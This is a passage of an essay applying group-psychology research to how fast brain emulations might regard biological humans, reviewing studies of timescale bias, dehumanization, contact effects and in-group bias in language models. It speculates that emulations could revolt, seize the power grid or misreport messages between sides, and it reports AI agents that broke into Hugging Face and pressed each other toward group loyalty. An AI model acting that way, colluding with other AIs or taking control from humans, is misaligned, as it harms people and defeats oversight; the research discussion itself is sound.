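Tajfel and Turner also used social identity theory to predict when a disadvantaged group will act together. They thought it depended largely on whether its members could leave. If they can, the ambitious ones try to join the better-placed group, and those who remain become less united. Members who can't leave have to improve the position of the whole group. Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam (1990) found support for this by telling students in an experiment that they had failed to enter a privileged group. The students tended to favor collective protest when that group was closed to everyone like them, but mostly preferred to protest as individuals when even 2% could get in.

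Humans could become emulations by uploading, but emulations might be unable to return to a biological body. If emulations were the privileged group, many capable and ambitious humans would upload, leaving the rest with fewer leaders. The newcomers would have recent ties to biological people, and emulations might hesitate to mistreat a group that supplied their new members. But if uploading were expensive, only the rich could do it, and everyone else would have reason to organize.

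If emulations were instead the deprived group, legally owned and unable to vote, they could not escape by becoming human again. They could improve their position only by acting together, which makes revolt more likely. A government could reduce this danger by letting individual emulations gain the same legal rights as humans, even if they had no way to return to a body. The theory treats a legal barrier much like a physical one, since both keep people from improving their position alone.

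People also accept a low position more readily when they think it is fair and can't imagine an alternative. Tajfel and Turner expected a group to reject its position fastest when it seemed both unfair and open to change. An enslaved emulation could easily imagine an alternative, because she would remember voting, owning a house and being able to quit her job. Her human memories would keep her attached to human friends but also make the loss of her rights harder to accept. If the emulations steadily grew stronger, the arrangement would seem more open to change.

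The dominant side can also become more hostile. Tajfel and Turner give the example of white Southerners, who thought of enslaved people as childlike but came to hate them openly once they were freed after the American Civil War. Humans who considered emulations useful software might react similarly if the emulations asked for wages.

Emulations would also be more likely to unite if they expected to suffer or prosper together. Before Tajfel, Jacob Rabbie and Murray Horwitz (1969) divided Dutch schoolchildren into small groups and gave a radio to every member of one group, often after tossing a coin. Children who won or lost together rated their own group more highly, whereas simply naming the groups had no clear effect. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, report that later experiments also found stronger favoritism when people felt they shared a common fate or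 were told they had chosen their group. Many emulations would have chosen to upload, and a law allowing officials to switch off any emulation would threaten them all. Without such a law, their fates might depend more on their local electricity grid than on the kind of mind they had. A blackout in Oslo would endanger the emulations there and the humans in its hospitals, but not emulations in Singapore.

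### How far a lifetime of memories would help

The boys in Bristol also had shared memories, but the code numbers hid which of the others were their friends. An emulation would know who her brother was. She would also have many other groups to favor, and a recent study of 25 nations suggests that similarity affects whom people help. Psychologists at the University of Cologne found that participants cared more about foreigners' outcomes when they thought those foreigners resembled them. On her first day, an emulated Norwegian teacher would probably find a biological Norwegian teacher more like herself than an emulated stockbroker from Texas.

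Tajfel and Turner also held that a group label affects people only once they accept it as part of who they are. People can come to accept a label if others use it for them long enough. Humans could therefore help create the group they feared by giving emulations separate courts, taxes and identity papers, and by blaming all of them when one committed a crime.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about what happens as the memories grow old. Most lasted an hour or two, and Robbers Cave lasted about three weeks. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through three weeks in half an hour of calendar time, and her last conversation with her brother would still be fresh in her memory. Caplan predicted that emulations would drift away from humans over a few of their own generations, which is far longer than any of these experiments ran.

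## Experiments on speed and the perception of minds

An emulation's memories of her brother might stay fresh, but talking to him would become difficult as soon as she sped up. At 1,000 times human speed, a sentence that took him five seconds to say would last 83 subjective minutes for her. She couldn't hear it directly, because a voice with a pitch of 100 vibrations per second would reach her as one vibration every ten subjective seconds. Her five-second reply would last five milliseconds for him, at a pitch far too high for him to hear.

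| Speed-up | Human's five-second sentence, for the emulation | Ten-minute phone call, for the emulation | Emulation's five-second sentence, for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 seconds | 20 minutes | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 | 25 seconds | 50 minutes | 1 second |
| 14 | 70 seconds | 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.36 seconds |
| 100 | 8 minutes | 17 hours | 0.05 seconds |
| 1,000 | 83 minutes | 7 days | 0.005 seconds |

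She could still understand him by recording his sentence and playing it back at a speed she could follow. But if she looked at him through a camera, his face would hardly move. Psychologists have some evidence that people see less mind in things that move much faster or slower than they do, which is known as timescale bias. Emulations with the same bias might come to think of biological humans as dim or barely conscious.

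### Four studies of timescale bias

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007), in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, first asked 240 people to rate animals, plants and a rock on two lines, for how fast each moved and how much it appeared to have a mind. The further something's speed seemed from a human's, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three groups. Brain weight did not predict the ratings of animals. But people might have had other reasons for seeing more mind in a dog than in a sloth or a housefly, so the later studies changed the speed and kept the targets the same.

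In the second study, 63 students watched nine short films of robots, moving shapes and action figures, including a plastic Godzilla. Medium-speed versions matched the pace of a walking adult. Slow versions ran at 0.07 to 0.45 times that speed, and fast ones at 2.5 to 8 times. The students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each figure seemed, and gave the highest ratings at medium speed.

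The third study used films of real people, actors who walked along a city street among other pedestrians at about 0.7, 1.35 or 2 meters per second. The 49 students who watched thought the actors walking at the average speed were the most competent and intelligent and most clearly had minds. This was true even of the first film each student saw, when they had no other actor to compare it with.

In the fourth experiment, 94 students watched a cartoon of a purple blob eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people behind it moved at its speed, about three times faster, or three times slower. Students saw the most mind in the blob when it moved at the same speed as the people around it. The effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings, and its statistical significance was borderline. Still, it suggests that people judge speed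 by comparison with whoever is nearby.

Morewedge and his colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that guessing what an animal wants is most useful when it moves at about one's own speed. A much faster animal will catch its prey whatever the prey guesses, and people can walk around a much slower one. The second is that people use themselves as the model of a mind, so they more easily see minds in things that resemble them. The researchers thought the speed people consider normal probably depends on their situation and their own group, so teenagers and old people might underestimate each other.

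### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) used the same street films but pointed out that the original questions had mostly concerned desirable qualities, such as intelligence. If people saw more mind in someone walking at normal speed, they should also think that person more capable of scheming and deceit. Instead, the 96 students in their main study rated normal walkers highest for good traits and lowest for bad ones. On a seven-point scale, normal walkers averaged 4.59 for good traits, compared with 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones. For bad traits, normal walkers averaged 3.92, slow walkers 4.21 and fast walkers 4.46.

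The students apparently saw the slow and fast walkers as worse people, rather than as people with less mind. Slow walkers seemed lonelier and more nervous, but also more patient. Because the study included only human walkers, the original explanation might still be right for robots and blobs. An emulation watching a biological human would fall between these cases, since she would know she was watching a person but would see almost no movement.

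Zhuzha's undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others* (2011), found no effect of speed. Her 64 participants watched people walk alone at speeds common on a college campus, between 3.9 and 5.7 kilometers per hour. Slow, medium and fast walkers received average ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of seven. How closely a walker's speed matched the participant's own also made no difference. The study was small, but the result suggests that the bias requires an abnormal speed or a crowd for comparison.

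In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025), ten people watched a robot arm pick up and put down an object. They judged the arm more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting the object, but more lifelike when it withdrew faster.

### Speeds that nobody has tested

All of these differences are tiny beside a speed-up of 1,000. The slowest film ran about 14 times slower than normal, and the slowest walkers moved at about a third of normal speed. To an emulation at 1,000 times human speed, a person walking down the street would cover less than five meters in a subjective hour. The nearest comparisons in the 2007 ratings are plants. On a line 115 millimeters long, people placed the human mind at 108, the sunflower at 11 and the rock at 6. But those people had no experience of being a plant, and knowing the reason for slowness can matter.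 People who watch a goal in slow motion do not think the striker has become stupid. An emulation would likewise know exactly why her brother seemed so slow, because she would remember living at human speed.

If emulations ran at five times human speed, which current chips might allow, the speed difference would be within the range shown in the films. It would also be easy to hide, because a recording of a human played five times faster would look normal to an emulation.

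Memory might protect humans less as time passed. If people take their idea of normal speed from their own group, an emulation who spent 50 subjective years among fast colleagues might come to see that speed as normal. She would still know why her brother was slow, but she might lose patience anyway, as drivers do with a slow car even when they know there may be a good reason for it.

Long waits could also make a human seem like a machine to an emulation. According to *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010), a car that responds perfectly predictably seems mindless, while one that stalls and lurches seems to have a mind of its own. An emulation with 83 minutes to guess the end of her brother's sentence might usually guess correctly, so he could begin to seem mindless too. A human who did something unexpected, such as cutting off the power, would seem to have a mind again.

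### Experience and agency

People can think something has less mind without treating it worse. A baby can't plan or reason much, but most people would find it very hard to hurt one. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, explained this by separating two kinds of mental capacity. They collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dog, a robot, a dead woman and God. Each survey covered either one mental capacity, such as memory, or a personal judgment, such as which character it would be more painful to harm.

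The answers about 18 capacities formed two clusters. One, which the researchers called *experience*, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness. The other, *agency*, included self-control, memory, planning and thought. People gave God much agency but little experience. Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. Believing that a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience.

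These correlations come from only 13 characters, and the division between experience and agency is uncertain. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, used a different method in four studies and found three clusters, which they called body, heart and mind. Each cluster included some experience and some agency.

If the two-part division is roughly right, humans would be safer if slowness made them seem less capable than if it made them seem less able to suffer. Most of the timescale studies asked about agency, so they give little guidance on suffering. The best available evidence is a pilot study in which Hernandez and colleagues asked 51 students about both kinds of capacity:

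| Capacity | Slow walker | Normal walker |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.12 | 4.98 |
| Attention | 4.18 | 5.04 |
| Consciousness | 5.16 | 5.24 |
| Feeling pleasure | 4.04 | 4.94 |
| Feeling pain | 5.06 | 4.86 |

Slow walkers seemed worse at planning and paying attention, and less able to feel pleasure, but no less able to feel pain. Each result is the average answer to a single question, so any one of them is weak evidence. If emulations reacted similarly, they might see humans as able to be hurt but unable to look after themselves. That would discourage cruelty, but it would not keep humans in control of anything important. Emulations might take over the power grid out of concern for humans, much as adult children who love their elderly father might take away his car keys.

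To much faster emulations, humans might also seem less able to suffer. A half-second wince would seem to last more than eight minutes, and a scream would be too low for an emulation to hear. She would know that the person was in pain, but she might not feel the distress that usually makes people stop hurting someone. In the earlier example, the emulation who diverted a town's electricity would accept five units of harm to humans for each unit of benefit to emulations. If human suffering became half as vivid to her, she might accept ten.

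### Does seeing less mind lead to harm?

Dehumanization means seeing or treating people as less than fully human, and many psychologists think it makes violence easier. *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2019) summarizes the main theories before criticizing them. One of these, Nick Haslam's 2006 account, distinguishes seeing people as like animals, lacking civility, rationality and maturity, from seeing them as like machines, lacking warmth and emotional depth. An emulation who watched a nearly motionless human face might see the person as like a machine, and one who waited a subjective day for a foolish answer might see the person who gave it as like an animal.

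In 2015, Nour Kteily and his colleagues developed a blunt way to measure dehumanization. They showed people a drawing of human evolution, from a stooping ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asked where various groups belonged on it. Over reports that Americans who considered Arabs "less highly evolved" were more likely to support discriminating against them. In another study she describes, people who thought sweatshop workers were less able to plan, or to feel love and pain, were more willing to accept sweatshop labor.

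Correlations like these do not show which came first. Someone who likes cheap shirts has a motive to believe that the people who sew them do not suffer much. Hanson similarly writes on Overcoming Bias that people dehumanize others partly to feel less responsible for how they treat them. Emulations could likewise take humans' property first and conclude afterwards that humans never had much of a mind.

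Over doubts that people who commit atrocities usually see their victims as less than human. Comparing people to animals is weak evidence of this, since American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to parasites and worms, but often the same text also called them swindlers, traitors and murderers, accusations that only make sense against humans. Over argues that people often credit hated groups with human qualities such as spite, jealousy and cunning, and that this can put those groups in greater danger. The Hedgehog Review's *Who Do We Think We Are?* (2021) describes a related argument by the philosopher Kate Manne, who thinks psychologists exaggerate how much seeing people as human leads others to treat them decently.

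Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) rejected this criticism in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*. They called Over's target a "straw man" and accused her of ignoring much of the research. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) also thought she had attacked an exaggerated version of the theory, but they welcomed some of her questions.

The disagreement matters less if dehumanization can be partial. A propagandist could believe that Jews were cunning enough to plot against Germany and still think their pain counted for less than a German's. The two sides also cite different kinds of harm. Sweatshop owners want cheap labor and usually don't want to hurt their workers, so it helps them not to think about the workers' feelings. People who commit genocide often believe they are fighting a dangerous enemy, which requires them to see their victims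 as having minds.

Timescale bias would therefore probably contribute more to neglect than to massacre. An emulated official who found humans slow and hard to sympathize with might let their hospitals run short of electricity. An emulation might attack humans because she feared they were about to switch off her data center, but that fear would require her to take their minds seriously enough to believe they could plan and keep secrets.

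### Slowing down and using intermediaries

In the comments on the same Overcoming Bias post, a reader argued that solidarity between emulations and humans would depend on whether they took part in the same rituals, an idea he took from the sociologist Émile Durkheim. A follow-up comment asked whether the difference in speed would prevent them from sharing rituals. To an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed, an hour-long funeral would last nearly 42 days.

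An emulation could slow down for a relative's funeral and experience it as an hour, but her fast colleagues would do six weeks of work in that time. If she slowed down for a ten-minute call to her brother, she would miss a week at the office. She might do this for a funeral but probably not for a chat, and her employer might object to both.

She could instead make a copy that always ran at human speed. If the cost of running an emulation were proportional to its speed, 1,000 of these slow copies would cost as much as one emulation at 1,000 times human speed. On current chips the saving would be much smaller, because most of the hardware is needed to hold the brain's state in memory. A slow copy could eat with her brother's family and, if she chose to age, grow old alongside them. She could also explain them to the rest of her clan, although its fast members would find her as slow as the family.

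A chain of intermediaries would help with that. If one member of the clan ran at 10 times human speed and another at 100, speeds would differ only tenfold at each link, and a five-second sentence would last 50 seconds for the next listener. Messages would still take time to arrive, and humans would have to trust every intermediary to pass them on accurately. An emulation who wanted a war could misreport what the other side had said, and neither side could easily check.

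Differences in speed would also divide emulations. An emulation running at five times human speed would be five times faster than a human but 200 times slower than a colleague running at 1,000 times human speed, so she might have more human friends than fast emulated ones. If Hanson's retired emulations slowed to human speed, they would look as motionless to the fast workers as any biological human would. Officials used to neglecting slow people would probably neglect these retirees too, which would give the retirees a reason besides protecting their savings to vote with the humans. In a sudden crisis, though, the retirees would react as slowly as humans.

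## Tests of group favoritism in language models

Emulations might also side with one another just because they were all software. Nobody can test that on an emulation, but researchers have tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, favor their own group. Language models learn to predict the next word of a text from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are much less like people than emulations would be. Still, no other software shaped by large amounts of human behavior has had its group bias measured.

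### Sentences about "we" and "they"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". After discarding very short and repetitive sentences, they had at least 1,000 of each kind from every model. A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted it as favoritism if a model's "we" sentences were positive more often than its "they" sentences, and as hostility if its "they" sentences were negative more often than its "we" sentences.

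Of the 56 models that could simply continue from the opening words, 52 showed favoritism and 50 showed hostility. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we" than for "they". If 30% of the "they" sentences were positive, about 45% of the "we" sentences would be. Hu and colleagues did the same analysis on sentences that people had written on the web, and on real conversations between people and chatbots:

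| Source of the sentences | Increase in odds of a positive sentence for "we" | Increase in odds of a negative sentence for "they" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models | 93% | 115% |
| People writing on the web | 68% | 70% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | 80% | 57% |
| Users in those conversations | 86% | 158% |
| Small models before training on partisan tweets | 86% | 83% |
| The same models afterwards | 361% | 550% |

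Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the average for web writers. Chatbots, which companies usually train further to follow instructions and to produce answers people like, showed less favoritism and less hostility. In one comparison of related models, training to follow instructions reduced hostility but not favoritism.

The last two rows come from an experiment on training data. Hu and colleagues further trained several small models on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, and both biases rose sharply. When they retrained one of these models after removing both the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and their negative sentences about "them", the biases fell to about their original level or lower.

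The same small model produced a sentence about "the evil Democrats" after training on Republican tweets, and one calling people "just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic ones. It had no side of its own, and used "we" for whoever seemed to be writing. On the web that is often a company praising itself, so advertising may account for some of the favoritism. The study shows that a program can learn the habit of dividing people into "us" and "them" from human writing, but it gives no reason to think that an emulated Democrat would start to think of software as "we".

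The tweets suggest a way an emulation's loyalties could drift, if people's attitudes also depend on what they read. At 1,000 times human speed, she would receive a human daily newspaper once every 2.7 subjective years, and nearly everything she read in between would be by other emulations.

### A preference for text written by models

Favoritism can also show up in choices. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films. Both descriptions in a pair were of the same item, but a person had written one and a language model the other. There were 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. This is how often the models, and a small group of human judges, chose the item with the model-written description:

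| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Laurito and colleagues used human judges to check whether the models' descriptions were simply better. If they were, people should have preferred them as often as the models did, but for products people mostly preferred the human-written ones. The researchers also tried to give human and model writers the same material. For products, GPT-4 reduced the original description to a list of facts, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models had to keep their abstracts to about the length of the originals. The researchers presented each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever item came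 first, in one case 73% of the time.

The human comparison is the weakest part of the study because only 13 research assistants served as judges, six for each type of item. Laurito and colleagues call the result preliminary. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), which answers a published commentary, points out that the human texts were real shop listings, abstracts and Wikipedia summaries, and that experts typically write the listings and abstracts. This makes it less likely that the models were just rejecting amateur writing, but it does not make up for the small number of judges.

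Nobody told the models who had written what, so they may have been responding to a style they liked. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the 21,828 valid choices to see whether each model especially liked its own writing. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, which could be chance. The analysis would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin, whose affiliations include the company Rankfor.AI, concluded that the models share a taste for model-written text and found no sign that they recognize and favor their own.

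He also reanalyzed an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which three of four models did favor passages they had written. The passages answered factual questions, so a model's own passage tended to give the answer the model would have given anyway. Members of a copy clan might find one another's arguments convincing for the same reason, even without knowing who made them.

Emulations could disadvantage biological humans through shared taste, even if they felt no group loyalty. After a few subjective centuries of talking mostly to one another, fast emulations would probably have their own slang, jokes and ways of writing a job application. An emulated manager might find a biological applicant's letter long-winded and old-fashioned, and sincerely believe she was judging it on quality. Human employers already judge applicants from disfavored regions or classes this way.

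### When models are told who is human

A more direct test is to tell a model which other participants are human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents (programs that use a language model to make decisions) into two arbitrary groups. Each agent chose one of 13 columns of payoffs for two recipients, as Tajfel's boys had, except that any gain for one recipient was a loss for the other. When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favored their own group. When the researchers described the other group as entirely human, the favoritism disappeared, and the agents chose columns near the middle.

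Wang and colleagues think the models had learned a rule about treating humans well, which suppressed a bias they would otherwise have shown. They report that the bias could return when the models were unsure whether the others were human. An accurate emulation would not have such a rule, because the rule comes from the training companies give chatbots they want to sell to humans. The emulation would have only the conscience and loyalties of the person who was copied.

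In another experiment, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong one. The researchers varied only how they described these seven:

| The seven participants | How often the models gave up their own answer for the wrong one |
|---|---|
| No description | 13.3% |
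| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| The model's own color group | 16.4% |
| The other color group | 4.2% |
| The same family of models | 16.4% |
| A different family of models | 6.9% |

The models followed other AIs somewhat more than they followed participants with no description. They did not clearly discount humans, since the drop from 13.3% to 11.8% when participants were described as human could be chance. They did discount members of a meaningless color group and models from a rival family. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to defer to users may protect human opinions, or that the models assumed the participants with no description were human. People are much more easily swayed. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people gave the obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when no group was mentioned, 58% when it came from their own group and 8% when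 it came from another group.

Letting the models reason step by step before answering removed most of the effect, but adding a single participant who gave the right answer did not. When that participant came from the other group, the models followed their own group's wrong answer even more often, 21.4% of the time. People usually find it much easier to disagree with a majority when one other participant gives the right answer. If emulations behaved like the models, a biological human who warned them that their colleagues were wrong might make them more likely to side with those colleagues.

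The instructions described some of the others as "AI assistants like you". The experiment therefore shows how models behave after someone has grouped them with other AIs and apart from humans, not whether they would make that distinction themselves. A newly made emulation might hear the same thing from employers and officials, but she would also have a lifetime of evidence that she was like her biological brother.

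A model's stated trust in humans can also differ from its choices. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models, mostly in mid-2024, to rate how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with 27 tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed each model ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and asked it to bet $100 on one of them. Each was the better predictor in half the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm more often than on the expert in all six tasks, and almost 70% of the time when predicting how well students would do.

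These bets are poor evidence of loyalty, because in the ratings the models trusted an "LLM agent", the label closest to what they were, even less than an "algorithm". But the bets are a good reason not to rely on asking emulations whether they trust humans. Observing how emulations assign important work would be more informative.

### Labels and experience

Other researchers have tested whether models reproduce Tajfel's results with the kind of groups he used. In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had agents from six model families interact for 500 turns. The agents came to trust their own group more only when they could see the group labels.

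Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of the label from the effect of experience. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided ten points at a time between a member of their own group and an outsider. In one version an agent had to give all ten away, and in the other it could keep some for itself. Favoritism is the number of points given to the group member minus the number given to the outsider. These are some of the results:

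| Model | Effect of the label when giving is free | Effect of the label when giving is costly | Further effect of ten rounds' experience when giving is costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

The label mattered much less when giving was costly. Chen thinks models are prone to act out their group membership when choosing between two groups costs them nothing. Tajfel's boys could not keep any of the money either, so their choices also cost them nothing. But in the 20-country experiment by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup, people favored their own group even when generosity cost them money.

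Experience mattered more. Agents that had seen each group favor its own members did the same, even among newcomers they knew only by label. Chen then gave the agents false histories. When these showed everyone sharing equally, favoritism nearly vanished. When they showed the agents' own group favoring the other group, all 15 OpenAI models favored the other group too. If a member of their own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 gave more to the outsider. Rewording the instructions changed the size of these effects, and in some smaller models it removed the effect of experience.

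Two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost exactly evenly. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies after ordinary rounds of play, but it responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of two polarized groups. Its fairness therefore seems to depend on the behavior it has been shown.

If emulations also followed their group's example, the first few could set a pattern for later ones, either by dealing fairly with humans or by cheating them. But an emulation would already remember decades of examples, nearly all from life among biological humans.

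Unlike people, Chen's agents did not leave a poor group for a richer one on their own, even when moving was free, though many of the weaker models moved if the richer group invited them. Tajfel and Turner expected ambitious people to leave whenever they could, so the models are a doubtful guide to whether humans would upload to join a richer group of emulations.

Language models may also have learned the expected result of Tajfel's minimal group experiment from the many descriptions of it on the web. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tried several classic psychology experiments, including this one, on an open model from OpenAI. The model modestly favored its own group, and did so less in an altered version of the task. It refused to divide anything by group 10% to 24% of the time when it had no assigned personality, but less than 5% of the time when instructed to be agreeable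 or disagreeable. A study that used the model to simulate human volunteers would therefore be measuring the effects of its safety training as well as its favoritism.

Group bias can arise without training on human writing. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, programs that learned only from images and rewards came to favor the color group they had more experience with, although enough good experiences with the other group could undo this.

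AI agents have also formed a group outside such experiments. Soffer and colleagues cite an investigation of agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective", and pressed one another to follow the group's norms, even to the point of dying for the group. They were exchanging messages while working on the same problem, so this looks more like loyalty to a team than to AI in general, and they may have picked up the names from stories about hive minds. Hanson expects emulations to identify mostly with their teams too. That loyalty would be enough to make emulations dangerous to biological humans if their team's task was to take something from humans.

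## Field experiments on contact between groups

An emulation whose team included biological humans might become loyal to them too. Since the 1940s, psychologists have hoped that this kind of contact would reduce hostility between races, religions and castes. Their main theory is the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). It predicts that people become less prejudiced when they meet members of another group under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share a goal, they cooperate to reach it, and law, custom or someone in authority supports the contact. Allport wrote "the more contact the more trouble" about casual contact, which he did not expect to reduce prejudice.

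Some of the early evidence came from public housing. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) describes a 1951 study that compared housing projects in Newark, which put black and white tenants in separate buildings, with those in New York City, which assigned apartments without regard to race. White women in the New York projects thought more highly of their black neighbors and supported interracial housing more. Hanson reasoned similarly when he advised letting emulations live and work among ordinary people.

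### How much contact helps

Pettigrew and Tropp combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was −0.21, so differences in contact accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was −0.29 in programs designed to meet Allport's conditions and −0.20 elsewhere, which suggests that the conditions help but are not essential.

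Most of these studies were surveys, and tolerant people may seek out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the correlation was stronger, at −0.28, when people had no choice about the contact. But one of their tests for missing unpublished studies reduced the overall relationship almost to zero.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019) found only 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations on average, but larger experiments tended to find smaller effects. The average was 0.016 in the three experiments whose researchers had published an analysis plan in advance. None of the experiments on race or ethnicity included anyone over 25, and none of the 27 systematically varied Allport's conditions to see which mattered.

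Researchers can measure prejudice in many ways and then emphasize whichever result looks best. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) therefore includes only experiments that researchers had registered beforehand, and only the outcomes they had named as most important. It covers 41 experiments with almost 40,000 participants. In the 25 that separated the effect of contact from that of other help, such as job training, the average improvement was 0.08 standard deviations. That is about enough to raise the share of people who do something friendly from 50% to 54%. The newest review, *Reducing Prejudice* (Clochard, 2026), covers 61 papers on face-to-face contact, whether or not the experiments were registered, and counts more outcomes from each.

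| Review | Studies | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck, Green and Green | 27 experiments | 0.39 |
| The same review | The 3 with advance plans | 0.02 |
| Lowe | 25 registered experiments | 0.08 |
| Clochard | 61 papers on experiments | 0.29 |
| The same review | The registered ones | 0.15 |

Contact therefore probably helps a little on average, but Lowe estimates that about a quarter of future programs would make relations worse, even if they met all of Allport's conditions.

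### Football, cricket, computer classes and a train platform

In an experiment published in 2020, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Iraqi Christians displaced by Islamic State to either all-Christian football teams or teams with Muslim players. Six months after the league ended, Christians from the mixed teams were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims. But Lowe notes that Mousa found no detectable effect off the field on whether players visited a restaurant in Mosul, went to a mixed social event or gave money to a mixed charity.

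In his own experiment, published in 2021, Lowe randomly assigned men in India to cricket teams drawn from one caste or several. He also chose their opponents at random, so some men met other castes mainly as rivals. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future match. They also traded and made friends with men from other castes who had not been on their team, though these effects were weaker and did not extend beyond the village. Playing against other castes seemed to worsen relations, but the estimates were imprecise.

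Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren worked with 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of religious riots. They offered some of the men 16 weeks of computer classes and randomly made each class either mixed or all of one religion. They reported in 2018 that the mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Several weeks after the course, men from mixed classes discriminated less when dividing money than men from single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination compared with no class. Men from single-religion classes gave more to everyone, but the increase was larger for members of their own religion.

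This result may be more relevant to emulations than the football teams. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would spend nearly all their subjective lives with one another. They could become far more generous among themselves without thinking any worse of humans, and humans would still get less when resources were divided. The evidence for this effect is inconsistent, though. Men from single-caste cricket teams became more trusting of every caste equally, and Lowe found no general harm from contact within one's own group in the five experiments that tested it.

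Ryan Enos studied much briefer encounters. In an experiment published in 2014, he sent pairs of Spanish speakers to wait on randomly chosen commuter train platforms near Boston at the same time each day. White commuters who used those trains became more opposed to immigration. The reaction was weaker among people surveyed after ten days than among those surveyed after three, so part of it may have been surprise. Paluck, Green and Green point out that the commuters were exposed to the newcomers but did not interact with them.

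Humans and very fast emulations might mostly have this kind of contact. Humans would see new data centers and power lines going up but would rarely talk to the emulations. The emulations could watch humans through cameras, but the humans would look nearly motionless, and timescale bias might make them seem less like people.

### One friend and everyone like him

In the football and cricket experiments, contact most improved relations with the people participants had met. Across the experiments that measured both kinds of outcome, Lowe found that the improvement toward the other group as a whole was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller than on measures that included the people met. Pettigrew and Tropp had found almost no such difference, but Lowe's comparison is more convincing because it uses the same contact and the same participants for both outcomes. An emulation might therefore go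 to great trouble for her brother and still neglect humans she had never met.

People can like a member of another group but treat him as an exception. Meeting more members might prevent this. Lowe and several colleagues tested this by having Hindus work for six days with either the same Muslim or a different one each day. Hindus with one partner formed more social and economic ties, while those with six changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Neither arrangement changed how Hindus behaved toward Muslims in general.

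Copying would make it harder for humans to meet a variety of emulations. A human who worked with six copies of one accountant would have six colleagues with the same personality, and might reasonably conclude that he had learned about that accountant rather than about emulations in general. This would happen often if most emulations came from a few hundred people, as in Hanson's scenario.

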